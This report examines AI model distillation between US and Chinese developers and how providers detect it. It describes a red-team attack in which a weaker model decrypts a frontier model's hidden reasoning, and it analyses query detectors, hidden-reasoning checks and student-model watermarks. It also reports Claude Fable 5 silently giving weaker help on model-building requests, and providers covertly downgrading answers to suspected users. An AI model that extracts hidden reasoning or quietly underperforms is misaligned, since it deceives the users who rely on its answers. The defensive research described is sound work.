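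Outside researchers have confirmed that the reasoning attack is possible. In early July, they tested it on services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. The tests support the accusers' account of the method but do not identify anyone who used it for training. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, discussed signs that some open-weight models might have learned from such reasoning, but told The Stack that there was "no proof".

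The best evidence that outsiders can check comes from Chinese researchers themselves. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 bilingual examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used plans generated by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate programming agents.

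These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have openly trained on the outputs of American models, which makes it hard to dismiss the general accusation as an invention. They don't show that anyone used fake accounts, and the projects were far smaller than the alleged campaigns. Chinese officials have not denied that distillation happens. According to a US official cited by Reuters, at talks in Chengdu in July they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

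Exchange counts are a much less useful measure of how the resulting models benefited. In February, MiniMax's count was more than 80 times DeepSeek's, but this does not mean that its models gained 80 times as much. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, while one answer to a hard maths problem may be a complete training example. The counts also combine different uses. Moonshot forwarded customer requests and saved only some of them, and most of Z.ai's exchanges were used to clean material it had already collected.

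The sample sizes in published experiments suggest that even the small counts could matter. If a tenth of OpenAI's 16,000 extraction requests succeeded, that would have produced 1,600 reasoning traces, more than the *s1* researchers used. But the quality of the traces matters as much as the number, and a student model that already reasons well may gain little from copying. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI developers, points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student's abilities also depend on the compute available to train it.

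Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It didn't give scores or describe the student models, which makes the claim less useful as evidence. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed outputs, but outsiders don't have the accused company's training data. A licensing authority that suspected that a model had been distilled from a licensed one would have the same problem, because the licensed model's developer has the query records and the other developer has the training records.

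### How much of Chinese progress comes from distillation

The US government has made the strongest claims. In the advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic was more cautious in February, saying that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

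Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Among outside commentators, Just Security concludes from the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, while the experts Shen quotes consider the case against Kimi K3 unproven. These positions are partly compatible, because a company can build a strong model itself and still use a rival's outputs to improve it.

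The people making the estimates also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that observers who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. Chinese developers have a commercial reason to stress their own engineering. A separate weakness in the agencies' reasoning is that a large and sophisticated campaign shows that a company badly wanted the outputs, but not how much of its model's ability came from them.

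In DeepSeek's own comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning, the distilled model led by 25.6 percentage points on competition maths but by only 2.7 on another maths test. These figures give a rough idea of how much distillation can contribute, which depends on the ability measured, even for a single model.

This suggests that distillation could explain much of the accused companies' progress in reasoning and agentic coding, the abilities that most of the alleged campaigns targeted. It is much less likely to explain their base models or new designs that make training cheaper. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may end up waiting for breakthroughs by the companies they copy. If so, distillation would help a company stay close behind the leaders but not overtake them.

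ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither the security agencies nor Anthropic's reports name ByteDance among the distillers. If its models kept pace with those of the accused companies, that would be evidence that distillation is not essential. But ByteDance is also far richer than most of its Chinese rivals, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of distillation. The account of the ban is also second-hand.

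Some Chinese companies reportedly also used Claude for work other than distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to help build training environments and research model designs, and that SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. If so, American models contributed to Chinese progress in ways that an estimate of distillation alone would not include. Most software companies use AI assistants in similar ways, but these two allegedly had no permission to use Claude.

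### The accusers' own conduct

Many critics object that the accusers built their models on other people's work. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The company settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion in September 2025, paying about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). The experts in Shen's article say that training on a model's outputs isn't intellectual-property theft, because copyright doesn't protect them.

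The first objection is about fairness and does not affect whether the campaigns took place. It weakens the accusers' description of the campaigns as theft, since the authors had copyright in their books and Anthropic probably has none in Claude's answers. The stronger case against the distillers is based on the terms of service and the alleged use of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys.

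American developers have also trained on other companies' outputs. American university researchers built several of the 2023 models trained on ChatGPT's outputs, including Vicuna, and *s1*, written partly by Stanford researchers, used answers from Google's Gemini. In 2023, The Information reported that Google had trained its Bard chatbot partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Google denied the report, and as in the later disputes, outsiders had no way to check either side's claims.

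American researchers have also distilled Chinese models. The *OpenThoughts* project, led by American universities, trained its student models on reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and compared it with DeepSeek's R1 as a teacher. Both companies had released their weights under licences that allow this, so the researchers did not need fake accounts. Their training method was otherwise much the same as the one the accused companies allegedly used with Claude.

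## How providers detect and hinder distillation through their services

Developer A has kept its model's weights private, so all of Developer B's prompts must pass through A's service or through a company that resells it. A can look for distillation by checking who opened the account, how the account behaves, what the prompts ask for and whether other accounts are sending similar ones. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot watch what people do with them.

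### From the account to the prompt

Providers first check customers when they sign up. In February 2026, Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Such checks work against people who sign up under false names but are much less effective against resellers, because the provider verifies the reseller and not its customers. The checks also require honest students and small firms to hand over more personal information.

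Providers also check how an account behaves. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the warning signs in the American agencies' September advisory include use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, sudden changes in identifying metadata, and a single subscription with as much traffic as a large company. An honest start-up that runs automated jobs overnight could show several of these signs, so the signs justify a closer look but not a ban.

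A reviewer who reads the prompts one at a time may notice nothing suspicious. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw in the campaigns, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. An ordinary business customer might send the same prompt. But Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. An analyst with a few datasets would not need that many, but someone building a training set needs thousands of different examples of the same skill.

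A provider that checks accounts separately will miss a campaign spread across many of them. If 300 accounts split 30,000 variants evenly, each sends only 100, which is normal for a business customer. The provider therefore also has to look for links between accounts. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, useful links include similar wording, shared payment methods and request rates. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

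A campaign may also be spread over several providers, each of which sees only a small part of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, including IP addresses, query volumes and timing. This reduces customers' privacy, because a company can find linked accounts only by comparing everyone's accounts, and sharing suspects' data sends some honest customers' details to other companies.

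### A detector that reads only the queries

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested how much a provider can learn from the text of the queries alone. Its detector compares a window of 1,500 queries, rather than each query separately, with past traffic that the provider considers benign. The window may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

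A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings end up close together. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the benign and incoming queries:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different benign queries, y and y′ are two different incoming queries, and k measures how similar two queries are:

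k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between embeddings grows. The width σ determines how fast it falls, and the researchers average the results for four widths. Suppose benign queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another and to the incoming queries, but the incoming queries have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. Then MMD² is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If both sets came from the same mixture of topics, MMD² would be about zero.

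The provider needs only benign traffic to set the alarm threshold. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from its past queries, calculates MMD² for each pair, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. It then compares each incoming window with 20 benign batches and raises an alarm if the average MMD² exceeds the threshold. The measured false alarm rate was 0.3% of benign windows, lower than the 5% one might expect, probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

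The tests used 14 pairs of attack and normal queries, based on four published methods of copying a model. One attack explored a model's medical knowledge, and the researchers compared its queries with medical questions from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The other attacks used prompts in the style of a reading test or text from Wikipedia. Their normal queries came from standard datasets, such as film reviews, news articles and yes/no questions. The researchers set aside a fifth of the normal queries to measure false alarms.

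They also adapted six older detectors to the same task. The table compares MMD with two of them. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of normal traffic, and PRADA looks for unnatural spacing between queries. All figures are percentages. The last five columns show how many windows each method detected at a given share of attack queries.

| Method | False alarms | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | 100% attack |
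|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

The drop at 5% occurs because the expected MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of attack queries in a window. At 10%, it is one hundredth of its value for pure attack traffic, and at 5% it is one four-hundredth. A larger window helps because it reduces the random variation that hides this signal. In a smaller test on five of the pairs, the detector found 74.4% of windows with 5% attack queries when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100.

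When attacks are rare, even a false alarm rate of 0.3% can make most alarms false. Suppose a provider checks a million windows, and 1,000 of them contain 10% attack queries. The detector flags 937 of these and about 3,000 benign windows, so roughly three alarms in four are false. A provider can use such an alarm to start an investigation, but it is poor grounds for a penalty.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose queries that looked more like normal traffic. In the one setting they tried, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%. The disguise also made the stolen data less useful, lowering the student's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. The researchers warn that a more determined attacker might do better.

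The detector depends on clean reference traffic. When attack queries made up 1% of the supposedly benign sample, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of that sample, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of benign windows. A provider that has missed a large campaign may face this problem, because its own records will contain that campaign's queries.

The test data may also make the task look easier than it is. Wikipedia sentences differ from film reviews much more than one programmer's request differs from another's, and the alleged campaigns of 2026 mostly sought coding and agent skills. MMD also measures how unusual traffic is rather than the intent behind it, so an honest firm that sends thousands of similar insurance claims to a model would look unusual too.

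### What the provider's records miss

Accounts used only to extract data are fairly easy to detect, even when each sends few queries, but extraction is harder to detect when it is mixed with other traffic. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. If the distillation queries are a small share of every account's traffic, checking each account separately will miss them. Analyzing the accounts together gives the detector more queries to examine, but the provider first has to find out that the accounts are linked, and some resellers strip out the metadata that would show this.

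The content of requests doesn't help a provider detect distillation if real users wrote them. Moonshot allegedly forwarded questions from its own customers, which would be as varied as other ordinary use.

The use of purchased conversation logs is even harder to detect. Suppose an honest customer uses Developer A's chatbot for a year through another company's app, and that company sells the transcripts to Developer B. A's records contain only normal conversations, so query monitoring cannot detect the sale. B has never had an account, so A has nobody to verify, monitor or ban. A can still make the transcripts less useful by leaving out the model's reasoning. SenseTime's alleged purchase of transcripts is an example of such a sale.

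### Hidden reasoning and the October safeguards

Many providers now hide the full reasoning trace from customers and return only the answer, sometimes with a short summary. In the web-agent experiment, which gives the best measure of the effect on a student, removing the reasoning cut the student's successes by about a fifth. The real loss may be smaller, because Chang and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can expand answers and short summaries into artificial traces that bring much of the benefit of the originals. Hiding the reasoning also offers no protection when the teacher grades the student's attempts, since the distiller then needs only the grades. It also prevents honest customers from seeing where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed.

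A provider that hides its model's reasoning still has to let the model use that reasoning later in the conversation. Claude's API does this by giving the customer an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the part of the conversation before the block. The API now checks that the block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the customer has chosen that option.

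The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. On several of the newest models, only the account that created a thinking block, or one linked to it, can now use the block. This also protects privacy, since reasoning can contain personal information that someone reading a shared transcript would not know was there.

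Some honest developers have to change their software to pass the check. Long-running agents often shorten the earlier part of a conversation to save space, and others add reminders or switch tools halfway through, any of which can fail the check. Dropping the affected blocks keeps the agent running, but the model then works without its earlier reasoning and may write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic offers its own methods for shortening conversations and changing tools without failing the check.

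Anthropic published its first results on 12 October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collect. Besides the limits on moving reasoning between accounts, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, along with bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. Anthropic also stopped older models with weaker safeguards from reading the traces of newer ones.

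*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a reduction of 90% to 99%. This measures what leaves the service, not how much worse the student models become. The figure comes from Anthropic's own monitoring, so it presumably leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. Distillers may also have moved to other providers.

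A large reduction can still leave a useful amount of data. One hundredth of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its distilled students. The comparison is rough because one figure is in exchanges and the other in tokens. But a student with a strong base model can learn from very few examples, so making an attacker 99% less productive does not necessarily reduce its success by the same amount.

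Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 of every million honest requests. The errors probably affect mostly people with a good reason to ask how a model reached its answer, such as teachers and auditors. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that honest customers can therefore be charged for wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic has also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It admits it doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold against new techniques.

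### Text that teaches less

A provider that wants to keep its model's reasoning visible can try to make the text less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes which tokens the teacher picks so that a student trained on them learns less, while the text stays useful to a reader.

The provider doesn't have B's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Let φ be the stand-in's weights and ℓ(φ) its loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as solving maths problems. A higher loss means worse performance. If the stand-in trains on a token v, its weights move in the direction ∇ log q_φ(v), where q_φ(v) is the probability it gives to that token. The effect on the protected task is approximately proportional to

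Δ(v) = ⟨ ∇ℓ(φ), ∇ log q_φ(v) ⟩

A positive Δ(v) means that training on the token makes the stand-in worse at the task. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

p′(v) ∝ exp( log p(v) / τ + λ Δ(v) )

where p(v) is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, the teacher writes as usual. Working out Δ separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. The provider can instead make a second copy of the stand-in with its weights shifted slightly in the direction ∇ℓ, and compare the probabilities that the two copies give to each token.

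For example, suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Training on the first would help a student (Δ = −0.5), and training on the second would harm it (Δ = +0.5). With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually picks the second. The customer loses nothing if both tokens begin a correct explanation, but gets a worse answer if the second begins a mistake.

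Raising the strength λ therefore increases protection but lowers quality, and every customer gets the altered text, including honest ones. In tests on maths problems, Savani and colleagues found that students learned less from this text than from the ordinary text of a similarly accurate teacher. How well the method works depends on whether Developer B's student reacts to the tokens as the stand-in does.

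Ma and colleagues (2026) change the trace after the teacher has written it. In the simplest version, a language model rewrites the reasoning, with instructions to keep the final answer correct and the text coherent. They report that this made the traces much less useful for training without lowering the accuracy of the teacher's answers. However, the customer reads different reasoning from what the teacher wrote, which matters to anyone who relies on the trace to check the model. Rewriting also takes extra computation for each response.

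### Worse answers for suspected distillers

The provider could limit the damage to honest customers by altering only the answers it gives to users it suspects of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this as one of three immediate actions. Help Net Security lists options including varying the responses, limiting the depth of the reasoning, reaching correct information by different routes and making the style inconsistent. The provider could also send suspected users to a weaker model without telling them, or use differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs to make extraction harder. Stronger differential privacy can make the answers less accurate.

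The agencies' summary doesn't measure the harm to a student model, but earlier experiments suggest which options would work best. Small changes to the content may achieve little, since students can learn even from incorrect solutions. Cutting the reasoning short would probably do more harm, as it did in the web-agent experiment. But a distiller may notice such changes. According to the advisory, the accused companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the data they collect, and a company that tests every programming solution before training on it can discard those that fail.

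An honest customer has no such system. If a detector wrongly flags a hospital's software supplier and the provider quietly switches it to a weaker model, the supplier may build a product on answers it believes came from the stronger one. Based on the earlier false-alarm calculation, if a provider altered the answers in every flagged window, about three quarters of those windows would be benign.

Anthropic has used a visible version of the same measure. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to send suspected distillation requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. It handled requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry the same way. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?"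 triggered a downgrade. A user who sees the notice can rephrase the question or complain.

Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard. Its system card, the technical document released with it, says that Anthropic limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as those on pre-training systems (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Users would not have known that they were getting weaker help. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) objects that the launch announcement omitted this category of requests.

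On 11 June, Anthropic said it would make these interventions visible by openly switching flagged requests to Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology, "We made the wrong trade-off", but says the change was for suspected distillation, which had a visible fallback from the start. The hidden safeguard applied to people building models by any method. The critics' objection to that safeguard still applies to the agencies' advice, because customers cannot challenge a decision they don't know about.

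Secrecy is useful because a distiller who notices the switch to weaker answers learns which accounts the provider has identified, and can then abandon them and discard those answers. According to Help Net Security, the agencies' compromise is to keep the changes secret from the operators but inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators. Evaluators need to know because automated tests can look much like distillation, with thousands of similar prompts from a few accounts. If the provider mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the test would measure the weakened answers, and a regulator relying on it could underestimate the model's capabilities.

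## How distillation can be detected in the finished model

If Developer B bought transcripts, or spread its queries too thinly for Developer A to notice, the remaining evidence is in B's finished model. An auditor then has to decide whether B trained that model on A's outputs.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, frame detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the teacher, and the alternative is that it is a student. The auditor calculates a score that tends to be higher for students, then finds the p-value, which is how often an independent model would score at least as high. If the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.02, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and flags the model. At that level, the test would flag about 2% of independent models by chance. The true positive rate is the share of actual students that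 the test flags.

The available tests differ mainly in what the auditor needs:

| Test | What the auditor must have | Access to the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprint | The original model's weights | Weights |
| Watermark test | A secret key that marked the teacher's outputs in advance | Answers to queries, though probabilities help |
| Reference-based test | Outputs from candidate teachers and an earlier version of the suspect | Token probabilities |
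| Shadow-model test | Dozens of purpose-built comparison models and a log of the suspect developer's queries | Token probabilities, or the suspect's preferred token at each position |

Weight fingerprints are patterns in a model's weights or internal activity that survive fine-tuning or compression. According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026), existing fingerprints are largely ineffective against distillation because researchers designed them to identify modified copies. A distilled student model has its own weights, so an auditor has to look at how it behaves.

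### How a watermark passes to a student

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's outputs that someone with the secret key can test for. Providers mostly use watermarks to recognise AI-written text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the pattern. The paper calls this radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images.

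In the scheme they mainly tested, software combines the secret key with the last few tokens of the text each time the teacher is about to write a new one. The combination picks out a "green list" that looks random to anyone without the key. In their main experiment, the software used the last two tokens and put a quarter of the vocabulary on the list. It then added 3 to the logit of every green token. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25% before, they now have

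0.25 e³ / (0.25 e³ + 0.75) ≈ 87%

If the teacher assigns 99.9% probability to a token that isn't on the green list, the watermark raises the green tokens' combined probability only from 0.1% to about 2%, so predictable text carries less of the watermark.

The student is trained without the key or the lists, but after a given pair of tokens, its training text contains green tokens more often than usual. Ordinary training raises the probability of whatever the text contains, so the student learns a slight preference for those tokens after that pair. The list for one pair is unrelated to the list for another, so the student learns the preference only for pairs that appeared in its training data. The auditor has to look for the preference after those pairs, usually by prompting the suspect model with text like the teacher's.

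To get a p-value, the auditor counts the green tokens S among N tokens of the suspect's text. If green lists cover a fraction γ of the vocabulary, an independent model should produce about γN green tokens, and the number of standard deviations above that is

z = (S − γN) / √( γ(1 − γ)N )

Suppose γ is 0.25 and the auditor scores 10,000 tokens. An independent model would produce about 2,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 43. A suspect model that produces 2,650 is 3.5 standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. If only 25.25% of the suspect's tokens are green, 10,000 tokens are too few to detect the difference, because the excess is 25 tokens, less than one standard deviation. With 600,000 tokens, the same rate gives an excess of 1,500 tokens and a p-value of about 4 in a million. Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens from models they could only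 query, and estimated that collecting that many would take roughly 10,000 queries.

The count can produce false positives if the auditor scores repeated text. A prompt from the teacher contains many green tokens, and any model may copy phrases from its prompt. When the researchers included repeated text, models that had never been trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The researchers fixed this by counting each combination of tokens once and skipping those that had already appeared in the prompt.

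The researchers generated 100,000 instructions and answers with Llama-2-chat-7B and fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. If the auditor had kept all the text the teacher wrote for the student's developer, marking 1% of the training text was enough to get a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ from the student's answers alone. Without those records, at least 10% of the training text had to be marked to get a p-value below 10⁻⁵, though 5% was enough if the auditor had the student's probabilities. The case without records is more realistic, because a distiller who uses resellers leaves no log under its own name.

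### Better marks and better tests

A watermark that depends on more of the preceding tokens is harder for a student model to absorb, because each combination of tokens appears less often in the training data. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-7B on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat. When the watermark used the three preceding tokens, it could not be detected even in a million tokens of the student's text. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, was already undetectable when it used two preceding tokens.

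Xu and colleagues tried to make the mark easier to learn. Their antidistillation fingerprinting adapts antidistillation sampling and its small stand-in model, but aims to teach the student the green list instead of making it worse. The method adds to each token's logit a multiple of

Δ(v) = q(v) · ( 1[v is green] − G )

where q(v) is the stand-in's probability for token v, 1[v is green] is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and G is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives one green token a probability of 0.6, another green token 0.05, and a token off the list 0.35. G is then 0.65, and the adjustments are +0.21, +0.02 and −0.23. An ordinary watermark would raise both green tokens equally. This one concentrates on the likely token, which costs the text less quality and which the student is more likely to learn.

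For the test, Xu and colleagues take the average probability g that the suspect gives to green tokens over n different contexts, and use the formula

p = exp( −2n(g − γ)² )

This calculation is deliberately cautious. With n = 10,000, γ = 0.25 and g = 0.265, it gives a p-value of 0.011, while the earlier count gave 0.0003 for the same excess. When the teacher was equally accurate on school maths problems under both methods, fingerprinting gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary green list gave 0.09. That is a clear improvement, but 0.01 is still modest evidence if the auditor is checking hundreds of models.

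Chang and colleagues, at Meta, kept ordinary watermarks and changed the test. They found that marked training text moves a student's weights in two directions. One is the direction in which any student learning the task would move, and the other is a faint direction specific to the key. An auditor who can only query the suspect doesn't see its weights, so the researchers estimate the direction from its answers:

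1. They take a small model of their own, called a probe, and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely.
2. They do the same with text from the teacher, marked once with the real key and again with each of 999 decoy keys that the teacher has never used for customers.
3. They remove the directions that answers from ordinary, unmarked models have in common.
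4. They measure how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches that of each key, and rank the real key among the decoys.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000. If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank, so it comes first on average once in 1,000 tests.

The researchers trained 1,200 students for each of three watermark settings, using 24 base models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, supplied solutions to maths problems. The table gives the percentage of students flagged at a significance level of 0.001:

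| Watermark window | Test against decoy keys | Counting favoured tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 29 |
| 2 | 66 | 12 |
| 3 | 45 | 1 |

Most of the students the test missed had failed to learn the maths, so an auditor would have less reason to care about them. But students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of a set of school maths problems, and the test flagged only 24% of these students at the widest window.

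Detection also depended heavily on the share of marked text. At the same window, and with a looser significance level of 0.01, the test did no better than chance when up to 10% of the training examples were marked, but it flagged more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. A developer could therefore escape detection by mixing one teacher's answers into a much larger collection. The auditor also has to test the subject the student learned from the teacher, because students that had learned maths showed almost no trace when asked about code or engaged in chat.

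### Removal and further training

A developer who suspects a watermark can try to remove it. Pan and colleagues tested methods that change the training text and a method applied to the finished student. They could remove the inherited watermark completely, and the second approach left the student about as capable as before. Their experiments covered one teacher and two small students, so the result may not hold for every watermark. Still, a regulator can't treat the absence of a detectable watermark as proof that a model wasn't distilled, particularly if the developer had reason to remove one.

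Ordinary further training can weaken the trace even if nobody intends it to. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time on text written by people, which raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still overwhelming evidence, but they had access to the student's probabilities. Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of access on students that went through different kinds of later training. The ranges cover the three watermark windows, at a significance level of 0.05:

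| Later training on unmarked data | Flagged from answers alone | Flagged using the student's probabilities on its original training text |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on maths in several languages | 21–33% | 99–100% |
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 3–6% | 92–99% |

A test at this level flags 5% of innocent models, so after fine-tuning on general reasoning the answers were useless. Compression made little difference as long as the model remained usable. The last column shows that the mark was still in the weights, but that test needs the exact text that B trained on. An authority that could obtain this text could compare it with A's records instead.

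The developer also has to mark the text before the distiller collects it. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The exchanges that Anthropic says Alibaba and Moonshot collected between May and July came from earlier models, so this watermark can't be used to settle those accusations.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

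Without a watermark, an auditor might check how probable the suspect finds the teacher's text. This works badly, because some teachers write text that every model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by using an earlier version of the suspect, or a close relative, as a reference. For each candidate teacher they calculate

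score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ_S is the suspect's average loss per token on that teacher's answers and ℓ_R is the reference's. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.9 on teacher X's text and 0.6 on teacher Y's. Y looks like the better match. But if the reference's losses are 1.2 and 0.65, the suspect has improved by 0.3 on X's text and by only 0.05 on Y's, so X is the more likely teacher.

The method identified the right teacher from a list almost perfectly for 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven publicly released students of R1. These results depended on having the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method never identified R1. An outside auditor often can't get a teacher's hidden traces, but the teacher's provider would have them.

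Deciding whether distillation happened at all is harder, because one candidate always ranks first, even if none is the true teacher. Rawat and colleagues flag a model only if the best candidate beats the second by more than a set margin and two different sets of prompts point to the same teacher. When they set the margins using other students of the same teachers, the test flagged 13 of the 19 students. It raised no false alarms when they removed the true teacher from the list. But when they also set the margin without using any of that teacher's students, the test named a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19. A regulator would often be in that position, since a new model may have a teacher that nobody has studied.

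The researchers also tried the method on models of unknown origin:

- QwQ-32B, released by Alibaba in March 2025, matched DeepSeek-R1 much better than any other candidate, compared with a preview of QwQ from before R1's release.
- DeepSeek-R1 itself matched OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview best.
- OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models matched R1 and the QwQ preview best, but the only reference from OpenAI was the very old GPT-2 XL.

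The researchers call these results preliminary. The QwQ result is the strongest, because the reference model is close to QwQ and the dates fit. The case against R1 is weaker. In a second test, based on o1's tendency to use unusual characters, R1's signal was more than ten times as strong as that of student models known to have learned from o1. The gap is so large that the reference, a much older DeepSeek model, probably accounts for part of it. Some Gemma models with no known connection to o1 also gave small positive results. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which had accused DeepSeek of distillation, and OpenAI helped fund the work.

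### Training models for comparison

Chen and Du trained their own examples of distilled and non-distilled models, known as shadow models. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning traces from the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another 50 on reference answers from a dataset. They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions.

For question i, let x_i be the suspect's result. The distilled shadows' results have a certain average and spread, and so do the independent ones. The evidence from that question is

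λ_i = log( probability of x_i among distilled shadows / probability of x_i among independent shadows )

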